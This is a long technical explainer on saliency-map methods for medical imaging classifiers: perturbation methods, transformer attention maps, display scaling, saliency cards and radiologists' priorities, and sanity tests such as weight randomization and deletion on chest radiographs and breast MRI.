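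If four masks have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, a pixel visible only in the first two gets their average, 0.8. A pixel with no effect tends toward the average of all four, 0.55, so the irrelevant background of a RISE map is not zero. With too few masks, the background also looks blotchy because some irrelevant pixels happen to be visible in the high-scoring masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. A study of factory inspection, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), still used 4,000.

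LIME divides the film into irregular segments of similar-looking pixels, called superpixels, and hides random combinations of them. It then fits a simple model, g, that predicts the score from which segments are visible:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each zⱼ is 1 if segment j is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the weight wⱼ becomes the segment's value on the map. The fit minimizes the squared error between g and the real model, counting the altered films that most resemble the original more heavily:

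Σ π(z) × [S(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the altered image and the original, and σ sets how quickly an altered image's importance declines with distance. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) also limit the number of segments with a nonzero weight, to keep the explanation short. They warn that if the real model is very nonlinear even for small changes to the image, there may be no simple sum of segments that describes it faithfully. The usual defaults are 50 segments and 1,000 altered images, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019).

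LIME cannot mark anything smaller than a segment, so the map depends heavily on how the software divides the film. *LIMEcraft* (2021) found that, in medical images, noise can change the segments and LIME is biased toward sharp boundaries between them. Its method lets users draw the segments by hand. On a chest film, automatic segments may follow the outline of the heart and diaphragm but group a faint pneumothorax with healthy lung.

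SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payout fairly among players. The players here are regions of the film, and the payout is the score. Starting from a fully hidden film, the software reveals the regions one by one and records how much each of them raises the score. A region's value is its average contribution over every possible order:

φⱼ = average over all orders of [S(earlier regions and j) − S(earlier regions)]

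In the effusion example, the left side adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 0.4. The right side gets 0.4 as well, and together they account for the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

With 50 regions there are more than a thousand trillion combinations of visible and hidden regions, so practical versions use a sample of them. Kernel SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but weights the samples so that the fit recovers the Shapley values. It treats the regions as independent of one another, which anatomical regions rarely are. For instance, a large effusion on one side can push the heart toward the other.

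SHAP and integrated gradients both divide the whole change in the score among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, whose values are 1 and 3 and whose baselines are both zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while the Shapley approach splits it equally. They call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Mathematical proofs single out integrated gradients only if the type of method and the path from baseline to film are fixed in advance, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

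All four methods must also replace the hidden region with something, so they share the baseline problem. A black patch over the lung might look like a pocket of air and raise a pneumothorax score. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that solid-color patches in digital pathology create artifacts that look nothing like tissue and distort the map.

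Software can also introduce a baseline by accident. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) explains that if the software applies the mask after rescaling the pixel values, the covered areas become zero on the new scale, which may be gray. Filling these areas with realistic tissue from a generative model avoids the artificial patch, but the map then depends on what that model generates.

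### What each map costs

Counting model runs gives a rough comparison of how much computation each method needs, regardless of the computer used. The table assumes a 224-pixel film and one finding.

| Method | Setting | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation | None | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer | 1 | 1, partial |
| SmoothGrad | 50 noisy copies | 50 | 50 |
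| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 steps | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
| Occlusion | 16-pixel patches and steps | 196, plus 1 uncovered | 0 |
| LIME | Default sample | 1,000 | 0 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 masks | 4,000 to 8,000 | 0 |

The gap narrows for a product that covers many findings, because each masked run returns the scores for every finding. RISE can therefore build ten maps from the same 4,000 runs. Grad-CAM can share the forward pass but needs a separate backward pass for each finding.

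Occlusion, RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's input and output, so a hospital could in principle apply them to a vendor's closed product. The hospital would need permission to submit thousands of altered images, and scores with enough decimal places to show small changes. The gradient methods and Grad-CAM require access to the network's internals, which usually only the developer has.

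The computation required rises quickly with image size. A digital pathology slide is so large that software normally analyzes it in many pieces, and Innani and colleagues estimate that a RISE-style map needs thousands of model runs per slide.

### Transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a 224-by-224-pixel image. It adds an extra element, the class token, which gathers information for the final prediction. In every layer, attention weights set how much information each element takes from the others. The model computes these weights in its normal forward pass, so displaying them takes almost no extra computation.

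The simplest attention map shows how much the class token takes from each patch in the last layer. By then, however, each patch has already absorbed information from the others. Attention rollout tries to trace the information back to its origin by multiplying the attention tables of all the layers:

R = Ã_L × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁, with Ã = ½(A + I)

A is a layer's attention matrix, averaged over the layer's attention heads. I is the identity matrix, which represents the information that each token keeps from the previous layer. If the class token takes 30% of its information from patch 5, and patch 5 took half of its information from patch 9 in an earlier layer, then patch 9 gets credit for 15% of the class token's information through that route.

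Rollout does not use the score, so it gives the same map for every finding. Poolpol and colleagues studied a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. Its rollout map for "malignant" is identical to its map for "no lesion". A patch can also receive a lot of attention even when its content hardly affects the answer.

Gradient-weighted versions make the map depend on the finding. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen score with respect to that weight and usually keep only the positive results. Gradient attention rollout combines these values across the layers. These methods require a backward pass and access to the gradients. Grad-CAM also works on transformers if the software arranges the patches as a grid, with 14 by 14 cells in this example.

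Transformers can also avoid the baseline problem. Because the patches are separate elements, software can block attention to some of them, which removes them from the calculation without replacing their pixels. Poolpol and colleagues used this technique to test saliency maps, and a perturbation method could use it to make them.

### Three-dimensional scans

The formulas are the same for CT and MRI volumes, but the coarseness of the grid is a bigger problem. Ma and colleagues used cubes of the head and neck 192 mm on each side, with one value every 2 mm, or 96 × 96 × 96 values. A standard DenseNet121 shrinks each side 32-fold, which would leave only 3 × 3 × 3 cells, each 64 mm wide. Ma and colleagues used a three-dimensional DenseNet121, and their Grad-CAM-type maps were diffuse and often spread beyond the tumor.

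In occlusion, a perturbation method, halving the step size multiplies the number of model runs by four on a film and by eight on a volume. For the cube with 96 values per side, steps of 16 need 216 runs and steps of 8 need 1,728.

Many models, including the breast MRI model, process a scan slice by slice and combine the results at the end. Its attention maps are computed separately for each slice, so Poolpol and colleagues multiplied each slice's map by the attention it received in the final stage. Without that step, an unimportant slice could look as striking as the one with the tumor. Gradients don't need this correction because they are computed from the final prediction for the whole scan.

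### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers in words, so it has no single pneumothorax score for a saliency method to explain. Xiong and colleagues asked six open models questions such as whether a chest film showed evidence of a given finding. When a model answered directly with yes or no, they explained the probability of that answer. When it reasoned step by step before answering, they explained the probability of the whole text, so the resulting map may partly reflect the model's choice of words.

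They adapted 11 existing methods. For Grad-CAM and several attention methods, they had to choose a layer, which they again did by measuring overlap with experts' boxes on the 144 spare questions. They ran integrated gradients with 36 steps and RISE with only 64 masks. Grad-CAM took an average of 0.53 seconds per question, RISE 2.49, occlusion 2.64 and integrated gradients 7.60.

Integrated gradients was slower than RISE even though it used fewer steps, because each step needs a backward pass through a very large model. At the same speed per mask, a RISE map with 4,000 masks would take about two and a half minutes, far too long for a junior physician who has 20 seconds to check a wrist.

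One of the 11 methods was to ask the model for the coordinates of its evidence. This takes about a second, but the coordinates are also generated text, and the procedure doesn't measure whether the marked area influenced the original answer.

Xiong and colleagues also propose MedFocus, which applies occlusion to anatomical structures. It finds 11 structures, such as the left lung and the heart's outline, and blacks out a box around each, as well as four left-right pairs. It measures how much each occlusion lowers the probability of the original answer, word by word, and reports the structure with the largest drop. If no occlusion lowers the probability by more than a quarter, it marks the whole image. Unlike a heat map, the result includes the structure's name, such as "cardiac silhouette". But MedFocus cannot single out a small nodule within a lung, because the lung is the smallest region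 it can mark there.

### From numbers to a picture

A saliency method outputs a grid of positive and sometimes negative numbers, which the viewing software converts to colors. Smilkov and colleagues found that this conversion greatly affects the impression a map makes.

Many displays drop the sign and show only the size of each value, which can hide useful information. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and colored positive values green and negative values red. The lesions had green rims and red centers, which suggested that the network relied on the boundaries. Without the signs, the rims and centers would have had the same color. Red in this example means evidence against a finding, whereas on most heat maps it means the strongest influence.

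Some displays multiply the map by the image to make it look sharper. Black pixels have a value of zero, so they disappear, as they do with a black baseline. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a display would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the model recognized the ball correctly. They also advise capping the highest 1% of values, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

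A threshold removes weak colors from a map, and the type of threshold affects how the map can look when the film shows no disease. Selvaraju and colleagues kept values above 15% of the map's maximum when they turned Grad-CAM maps into boxes. Xiong and colleagues kept the top tenth of the nonzero values. If a map has nonzero values at every pixel, this second rule always marks about 5,000 of the 50,176 pixels on a 224 × 224 film, whether the disease is large, small or absent.

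The overlay's opacity determines how much of the image remains visible under the color. At 50%, the overlay halves the contrast of the anatomy beneath it, which could make a faint fracture line invisible. Radiologists therefore need to be able to switch the overlay off.

Scaling is the step most likely to mislead. Software commonly divides each map's values by that map's maximum, so the strongest point on every film appears in full red. The table shows two imaginary films on which Grad-CAM marks the same three cells.

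| | Film with a score of 0.51 | Film with a score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.04 | 4.60 |
| Values of the three cells | 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Values after scaling | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |

The evidence on the second film is 100 times stronger, but the two overlays are identical. A physician who sees a red patch on the first film cannot tell from the colors that the model was close to undecided. Boggust and colleagues would call this a failure of perceptual correspondence, the property that the signal a person sees in a map reflects how confident the model is. Scaling each slice of a scan separately causes the same problem within a single patient, since even a slice that hardly mattered gets its own red peak.

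A developer can instead divide every map by one fixed number, such as a high value from a large set of test films. The film with a score of 0.51 would then show only a pale tint. Each finding and each method would need its own number, and some correct but weak findings would become hard to see. A fixed scale would not help attention rollout, because its values add up to 1 on every film, however confident the model is. Whatever the scale, the overlay should appear next to the model's score, and the vendor should document how the software turns values into colors.

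## Ranking the properties that matter: what radiologists and other users put first

No saliency method has every desirable property, so even a team that knows who will read its maps has to decide which properties to insist on. Boggust and colleagues developed saliency cards to help with this decision. Each card is a short standard document that describes one method, shows an example of its maps and summarizes what researchers know about it under ten attributes. The cards resemble the model cards and datasheets used for models and data sets. The attributes come from a review of 25 papers on saliency methods and 33 evaluations.

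The 2022 preprint, *Beyond Faithfulness*, covered nine attributes and included interviews with three radiologists. The published version, *Saliency Cards* (2023), added a tenth attribute and included interviews with nine people, only one of them a radiologist.

MIT News reports in *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models* (2023) that many people choose a method because it is popular or a colleague has used it. Boggust and colleagues consider faithfulness, the standard researchers tend to use, too blunt. A readable map has to leave out most of what happens inside a network, and a method can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. Boggust's team therefore split faithfulness into narrower properties and added others, covering how much computation a method needs and how easy its maps are to read.

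### The ten attributes

Determinism is one of five attributes that describe how a method works. Boggust and colleagues illustrate it with a melanoma classifier, for which LIME gave different maps in two runs on the same image. These differences matter because a small area of the lesion or the skin around it can decide the diagnosis. Reading several runs together takes time, but relying on a single run could skew the dermatologist's judgment.

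Hyperparameter dependence covers how many settings someone has to choose and how strongly they affect the map. One example is the black baseline that hides a fracture line. Another would be a SmoothGrad noise level that a developer tuned on films from one hospital and never checked on portable films from another. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) point out in *SAM* that people often set such values arbitrarily or by trial and error, and argue that a map's correctness is in doubt if it depends heavily on them.

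A model-agnostic method, such as LIME, needs only the model's input and output. This matters to a hospital that wants to compare two vendors' fracture detectors but has no access to the models' internals.

Computational efficiency is how quickly a method produces a map. Boggust and colleagues timed plain gradients and Grad-CAM at roughly 0.01 seconds for a 224-by-224-pixel image and LIME at roughly 10 seconds. At those speeds, mapping every slice of a 300-slice CT scan would take about 3 seconds with Grad-CAM and about 50 minutes with LIME.

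Semantic directness is how easily a particular group of users can understand what the values mean. An emergency physician needs little help to understand "the score fell this much when the software covered this area". A LIME value is harder to explain because it comes from a second, simpler model.

Three attributes describe how the map responds to changes in the image, the labels or the model. Input sensitivity means the map follows the model's response to a change in the image. If a radiographer brightens a film slightly and the pneumonia score stays the same, the map should also stay the same. If erasing a letter from the film lowers the score, the letter should have had a nonzero value in the original map.

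Label sensitivity, the attribute added in 2023, is whether a saliency map changes when the model's training labels change. To test it, researchers can shuffle the pneumonia labels on a set of chest films and train a second classifier on them. That classifier cannot learn what pneumonia looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a classifier trained on the correct labels.

A saliency method has model sensitivity if its maps change when the network's parameters change. Suppose a vendor retrains its product on a hospital's own films and the hospital compares maps from before and after. If the method hardly responds to the parameters, the maps will look alike even if the model now works quite differently.

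The last two attributes concern what a person sees. Minimality is how few unnecessary regions a map marks. On a mammogram, a single patch over a mass is more minimal than speckle across the whole breast.

A saliency map has perceptual correspondence if the signal a person sees in it matches the importance scores behind it. Boggust and colleagues tried two methods on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The plain gradient map looked random, as it should. Integrated gradients with a black baseline produced what looked like a meaningful pattern, because the photograph had dark areas. Boggust and colleagues warn that a map of a mammogram might highlight white areas indiscriminately in the same way and seem to justify further treatment.

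Cards are also least reliable for perceptual correspondence. Boggust and colleagues found far less research on how to measure it than on input or model sensitivity. They also list localization tests under it, including the hit rate. A method can therefore get a good entry because its maps highlight lesions, which doesn't show that a brighter color means a stronger influence. A team should check which test the entry is based on.

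### What the radiologists wanted

The three radiologists interviewed in 2022 did not need experience with machine learning. Each discussed the attributes with the researchers for about 30 minutes, using chest radiographs as examples. In the 2023 study, the researchers discussed only five attributes with the radiologist. He considered determinism, low hyperparameter dependence and perceptual correspondence essential, and minimality and semantic directness unimportant.

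Determinism mattered because radiologists rarely encounter medical technology that gives a different answer each time it processes the same data. If a saliency map can change between runs, they may wonder whether a marked spot would appear again.

The concern about settings was largely about who chooses them. A vendor's engineers might pick an unsuitable baseline, and the radiologist would have no way to notice, so a method with no such setting is safer.

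The view on minimality surprised the researchers because developers often assume clinicians want sharp, clean maps. Radiologists are used to background noise in their images and use it to judge how uncertain a measurement is. They might take a perfectly clean map as a sign of certainty the model doesn't have.

That reasoning doesn't carry over well to saliency maps from radiographs, where more grain means less reliable brightness values. According to the 2022 preprint, plain gradient maps look noisy when the gradients of the important pixels have leveled off and the software then rescales each map. Gradients often level off when the model is very confident, so a radiologist who took the speckle for doubt could mistake a confident prediction for an uncertain one.

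Semantic directness seemed unimportant because radiologists already read MRI scans with a limited understanding of the physics. Boggust and colleagues think radiologists could use saliency maps in the same way, as long as they know how. But radiologists spend years learning to read MRI scans, and surgery and pathology results show them when they were wrong. Hardly anyone finds out later whether a saliency map was right, so a radiologist who misunderstands the colors could continue to do so.

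### Why other users disagreed

A consultant and another participant in the 2023 study prioritized model agnosticism and computational efficiency. A consultant may work with a different kind of model for every client, so a method that works on only one type of network is of limited use.

The developers' priorities also conflicted with the radiologist's. Boggust and colleagues note that a method with many settings can suit developers with the time and skill to tune it. A developer can also run a method whose output varies randomly 20 times and look at the spread, which a radiologist with a full worklist cannot do.

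A biologist's priorities also conflicted with the radiologist's. For instance, a biologist who uses saliency to decide which parts of a protein to alter would want few marked positions, because each one requires an experiment. The experiment would also expose a wrong mark, so a misleading map might waste a few weeks of work, whereas in a hospital it could contribute to a misdiagnosis.

According to MIT News, no two participants had the same priorities, even when they had the same job, so one radiologist's answers are a poor basis for generalizing about radiologists. A hospital would do better to hold its own half-hour interviews with the people named in its requirement statement. The published study suggests that this is feasible, since the radiologist had no background in machine learning and could still use the cards to help choose a method.

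### Properties that conflict

Minimality can work against perceptual correspondence. Removing weak values makes a map quick to read, but the reader can no longer tell whether the remaining patch stood out clearly or only slightly. Boggust and colleagues would therefore accept a messier map in radiology, where a misleading signal could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Model-agnostic methods are usually slow because they have to run the model many times. Boggust and colleagues found no method in their survey that was both model-agnostic and computationally efficient, and they don't know whether one is possible. Speed matters less for a job such as an audit, which the hospital can run overnight.

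Boggust and colleagues noticed that methods producing more minimal maps generally have more settings, because they rely on smoothing or on penalties that someone has to tune. SmoothGrad also takes about 20 times as long as the method it smooths and makes a deterministic method random. For the radiologist in the 2023 study, using SmoothGrad would mean losing two essential properties to gain minimality, which was unimportant.

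SHAP helps with one of the radiologist's essential properties but can fall short on another. In theory, it gives equal values to regions with equal influence and zero to regions with none, which helps perceptual correspondence. But practical versions rely on random samples, so the map can change from run to run.

### Six methods compared

The table draws mainly on the two versions of Boggust and colleagues' work. Two rows come from *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which tested eight methods on chest radiographs. The researchers replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether each method's maps changed enough. "Untested" marks a gap in these results, which other evaluations may have filled.

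| | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Yes | No | Yes, with a fixed baseline | Yes | No | No |
| Main settings | None | Noise level, number of copies | Baseline, number of steps | Layer, enlargement method | Sampling, simple model | Replacement values, simple model |
| Works on a closed model | No | Only if the smoothed method does | No | No | Yes | Yes |
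| Approximate time per image | 0.01 s | 20 times the smoothed method | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Input: map unchanged by a uniform shift in pixel values | Yes | Depends on the smoothed method | Depends on the baseline | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Model: map changes with random weights, pneumothorax | No | No | No | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| Model: map changes with random weights, pneumonia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Untested | Untested |
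| Minimality | Low | Higher than plain gradients | Can be higher than plain gradients | Coarse areas | Few segments | Few regions |
| Perceptual correspondence | Can hide important areas | Untested | Can mimic the image | Untested | Untested | Good in theory |

The table leaves out label sensitivity, which the 2022 comparison did not cover, and semantic directness, which depends on the user.

The two rows on random weights show how much an entry can depend on the model and films tested. Based on earlier tests, Boggust and colleagues had recorded plain gradients and integrated gradients as sensitive to the model's parameters. In the experiments by Arun and colleagues, plain gradients failed for pneumothorax and passed for pneumonia, while integrated gradients failed for both. Guided backpropagation had done poorly in the earlier tests but passed for both diseases. A hospital should therefore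 give more weight to a test on its own kind of images than to a general entry on a card.

Boggust and colleagues also found that evaluations typically cover only some methods, which made it hard for their participants to compare methods evaluated with different tests. Readers can easily mistake an empty cell in the table for a neutral result. LIME, for example, has no failures in the table, but only because it has no results for the tests that other methods failed.

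### Plain gradients or LIME?

In the 2022 preprint, Boggust and colleagues suggest that plain gradients might suit radiology better than LIME. They argue that radiologists probably need determinism and perceptual correspondence and can do without minimality and semantic directness. This suggestion is based on interviews with only three radiologists, and some of the reasoning is the researchers' own extrapolation.

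The case is strongest on determinism, which plain gradients have and LIME lacks. How much this matters depends on how far LIME's maps vary. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, using the same segments every time, and compared how the runs ranked the ten most important segments. Agreement averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). So LIME can be fairly stable when the segments are fixed. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of the method's problems, lists other reasons its maps can vary significantly, including small changes in the input or the model.

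A vendor could try to make LIME repeatable by fixing the random seed, the starting number from which software generates its random choices. Buyers should check that this works, because *MRxaI* (2023), which tested explanation tools on brain MRI, warns that LIME can produce different explanations even with the same image and seed. Even if it does work, fixing the seed only hides the problem, because the radiologist would never find out that LIME might have marked a different area with another seed. Using more altered images makes the result less arbitrary, but it also makes LIME slower, and LIME is already slow.

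Plain gradients also vary between models, even though they are deterministic for any one model. Arun and colleagues compared maps from two network designs trained on the same pneumothorax films. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, plain gradients averaged 0.169, the lowest of the eight methods. They also did poorly when the researchers trained the same design twice. A radiologist would get the same map for a film every time until the vendor retrained the model, and might then get a very different one. This isn't necessarily a fault, because two models can reach the same answer from different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ.

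Other results are stronger evidence against plain gradients, which failed every test that Arun and colleagues ran on pneumothorax films and passed only the random-weights test on pneumonia films. To test localization, the researchers averaged the experts' outlines from other films into one fixed map and used it for every patient. Even this map located the pneumothorax better than plain gradients did. LIME was not among the eight methods tested, so these results don't strengthen the case for it.

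The 2022 comparison can't support a preference between plain gradients and LIME on perceptual correspondence. It lists a known weakness of plain gradients, that leveled-off gradients can mask important features, but has no entry for LIME.

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* did include both methods among the 16 that the researchers tested on MRI scans of brain tumors with the help of six neurosurgeons. None of the 16 reliably showed how the model had reached its decision or whether the decision was right. The paper cites one study that favors plain gradients, which matched doctors' outlines of early cancer in endoscopic images better than four other gradient-based methods did, but that study did not include LIME.

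LIME has also performed poorly on chest films. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) tested LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on 921 radiographs with boxes drawn by radiologists. All three often missed the boxes, and their most important pixels overlapped little. Chapagai and colleagues found that, for their convolutional network at Stanford, LIME maps tended to concentrate less on the chest for correct flags than for wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong flag, the correct flag had the more concentrated map about 41% of the time.

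Neither method is an obvious choice for a radiologist. Grad-CAM, which the preprint's comparison leaves out, looks better than both by the radiologist's own priorities. It is deterministic, has few settings and passed the random-weights test on both sets of chest films. But its maps are coarse, and its perceptual correspondence remains in question, particularly if the viewer scales every map to its own maximum.

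Even good entries don't show that a map will help with a diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues also randomized part of the network and found that the Grad-CAM maps changed greatly. But measuring how much the maps concentrated on the chest hardly helped to identify wrong flags at the training hospital.

The scorecard that Lago and colleagues propose includes usefulness, a criterion that saliency cards lack. They define it as the explanation's effect on how well people perform the task. In their demonstration with synthetic mammograms, they measured the other three criteria (consistency, plausibility and fidelity) but not usefulness.

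## Testing whether a map reflects the model

A saliency card describes how a method behaved on other people's models, so a team has to test a candidate method on its own model. It can scramble the model's weights, remove the regions the map marks, retrain the model or alter the image slightly, then check whether the map and the model's score respond as they should. These tests don't require experts' outlines of the disease, which help to check whether the map marks the disease.

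### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the easiest of these tests to run. The tester computes a map for a film, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same film. The randomized network can't tell a pneumothorax from a healthy lung, so if the first map showed how the trained network told them apart, its pattern should not reappear in the second. The method passes if the two maps look unrelated. If they are nearly the same, the map comes mostly from the film itself, and a developer can't use it to find faults in the model.

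On photographs and small test images, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from both failing methods hardly changed no matter how much of the network was randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a model.

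After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird, but the original pattern of positive and negative values was gone. The correlation with the original map fell to about zero when they kept the signs but stayed high when they used absolute values. Many clinical displays drop the signs, so a team should compare the overlays its radiologists will see as well as the raw numbers.

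Testers also have to decide how much the map from the randomized model must differ from the original. Arun and colleagues passed a method if these two maps resembled each other less than maps of different patients did. Guided backpropagation passed this test on chest films. The test may be lenient for methods that trace edges, because chest films of different patients have similar edges.

Whether a method passes also depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed.

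A clear failure is still informative. In *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), maps from Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM, had correlations of 1.000 and 0.920 with the originals after the network could no longer classify. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights, and the map could still mark the wrong regions.

### Deleting and inserting the marked regions

The deletion test checks how well a map ranks regions by their effect on the model's score. The tester removes regions from the image one at a time, starting with the highest value on the map, and reruns the model after each removal until no regions are left. If the ranking is good, the score falls early. The insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the regions in the same order, so a good ranking should make the score rise early.

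Suppose a film has a pneumothorax score of 0.90 and a tester divides it into four equal regions. Map B ranks the regions in the reverse order of map A.

| Share of the film removed | Score, following map A | Score, following map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area under the curve | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The area under the curve is roughly the average score across the steps of the test. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. Map A does better on both, with an insertion area of 0.60 against 0.30.

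An area of 0.30 means little by itself, because some models lose confidence whatever the tester removes. The tester should also delete regions in random order. A method passes only if it clearly beats the random order.

Like occlusion, the test has to replace each removed region with something, and on radiographs the replacement can make the result unreliable. A classifier learns from films on which ribs and lung tissue continue across the image. A black square over the upper lung has straight edges and no texture, and probably no training film contained anything like it. Training shapes the model's scores for films similar to the training films, but doesn't ensure that the model will respond to the square in any particular way.

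Suppose a tester places a square over an area that the map scored high, and the model's score falls from 0.90 to 0.40. Some of the drop may come from the lost evidence and some from the odd-looking square, but the deletion test counts all of it in the map's favor. To help separate the two effects, the tester can cover an area of the same size that the map scored low, such as the shoulder. If that lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.45, the square itself probably caused most of the first drop.

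Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They tested seven saliency methods on 116 breast MRI samples, removing 5% of the image at a time. They replaced the removed patches with black, white or the scan's own minimum intensity, or blocked the transformer's attention to them. The black they used was darker than anything in the test scans. The table gives the deletion areas for three of the methods and for a random order.

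| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Minimum intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention blocked | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The best map barely beat a random order when patches were blacked out, but beat it by a large margin when attention was blocked instead. HiResCAM went from slightly worse than random to clearly better, although neither the maps nor the model had changed.

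Poolpol and colleagues correctly conclude that the ranking depends on the protocol, but Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the top two methods with every kind of removal, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped each time. Grad-CAM did best at insertion (0.637, against 0.505 for a random order), while gradient attention rollout did best over the first 30% of deletion. The first 30% probably matters more to a radiologist who only looks at the brightest patch.

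Part of the advantage of these two methods came from explaining one particular class. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes raised its deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. A comparison with plain attention rollout, which gives the same map for every class, therefore partly reflects whether a map is specific to one class. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

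Deletion may also favor coarse maps. *SVD-Fusion CAM* proposes a method that produces finer maps and did worse than most other methods at deletion on medical images. The paper argues that removing scattered pixels damages an image less than removing one solid blob. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the paper whose own method scored poorly.

### Training the model again

Hospitals that expect software updates will want to know whether the maps stay similar after retraining. The tester trains the same network design twice on the same films, with different random starting weights, and compares the maps. Similar maps count as a pass, but different maps are harder to interpret because the two networks may rely on different evidence.

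If two networks produce different maps, running the deletion test on both networks with both maps can help show why. If each map works better on its own network than the other map does, the networks probably differ. If neither map beats a random deletion order, the method is a more likely cause.

*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared three models for diagnosing lung cancer on CT. Agreement between the models was above 0.99 for their predicted probabilities but below 0.26 for their LIME explanations. The paper concludes that the models reached the same diagnoses through different visual reasoning. Before accepting that conclusion, a team could run LIME twice on one model to see how much of the disagreement comes from LIME's own randomness.

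The choice of saliency method can change which model seems more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest radiographs into five classes. For 2,430 films that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning, the final stage of training, they compared each network's maps from those two points. The table shows the average overlap between the two maps, where 1 means identical areas.

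| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

For COVID-19 films, InceptionV3 ranked first for stability with LayerCAM, with an overlap of 0.720, but second with Grad-CAM++, with an overlap of 0.404. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods. A vendor with an InceptionV3 product could therefore report only the LayerCAM result and claim the most stable explanations.

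High stability can also be a bad sign. When *SVD-Fusion CAM* randomized a network, LayerCAM was one of the two methods whose maps hardly changed. If LayerCAM behaves similarly here, some of its stability would come from the films, which stayed the same.

### Four criteria on chest radiographs

Arun and colleagues combined several of these tests. They used 10,675 films labeled for pneumothorax, with the disease outlined pixel by pixel, and 14,863 labeled for pneumonia, with boxes. They tested whether maps from eight methods located the disease, changed when the network's weights were randomized, and stayed similar after retraining and in a second network design, DenseNet121. Most tests used InceptionV3.

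The localization test treated each pixel's map value as a prediction that the pixel was diseased. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the map marks most of the diseased pixels and few others. The minimum standard for localization was the average outline from other films, and for the two similarity criteria it was a similarity of 0.5.

In the table, the first answer in each cell is for pneumothorax and the second for pneumonia.

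| Method | Beats the average outline | Changes with random weights | Similar after retraining | Similar in another design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | No / No | No / Yes | No / No | No / No |
| SmoothGrad | No / No | No / Yes | No / No | No / No |
| Integrated gradients | No / No | No / No | No / No | No / No |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | No / No | No / Yes | No / No | No / No |
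| Grad-CAM | No / No | Yes / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No / No | Yes / Yes | No / Yes | No / No |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No / No | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |
| XRAI | Yes / Yes | No / No | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |

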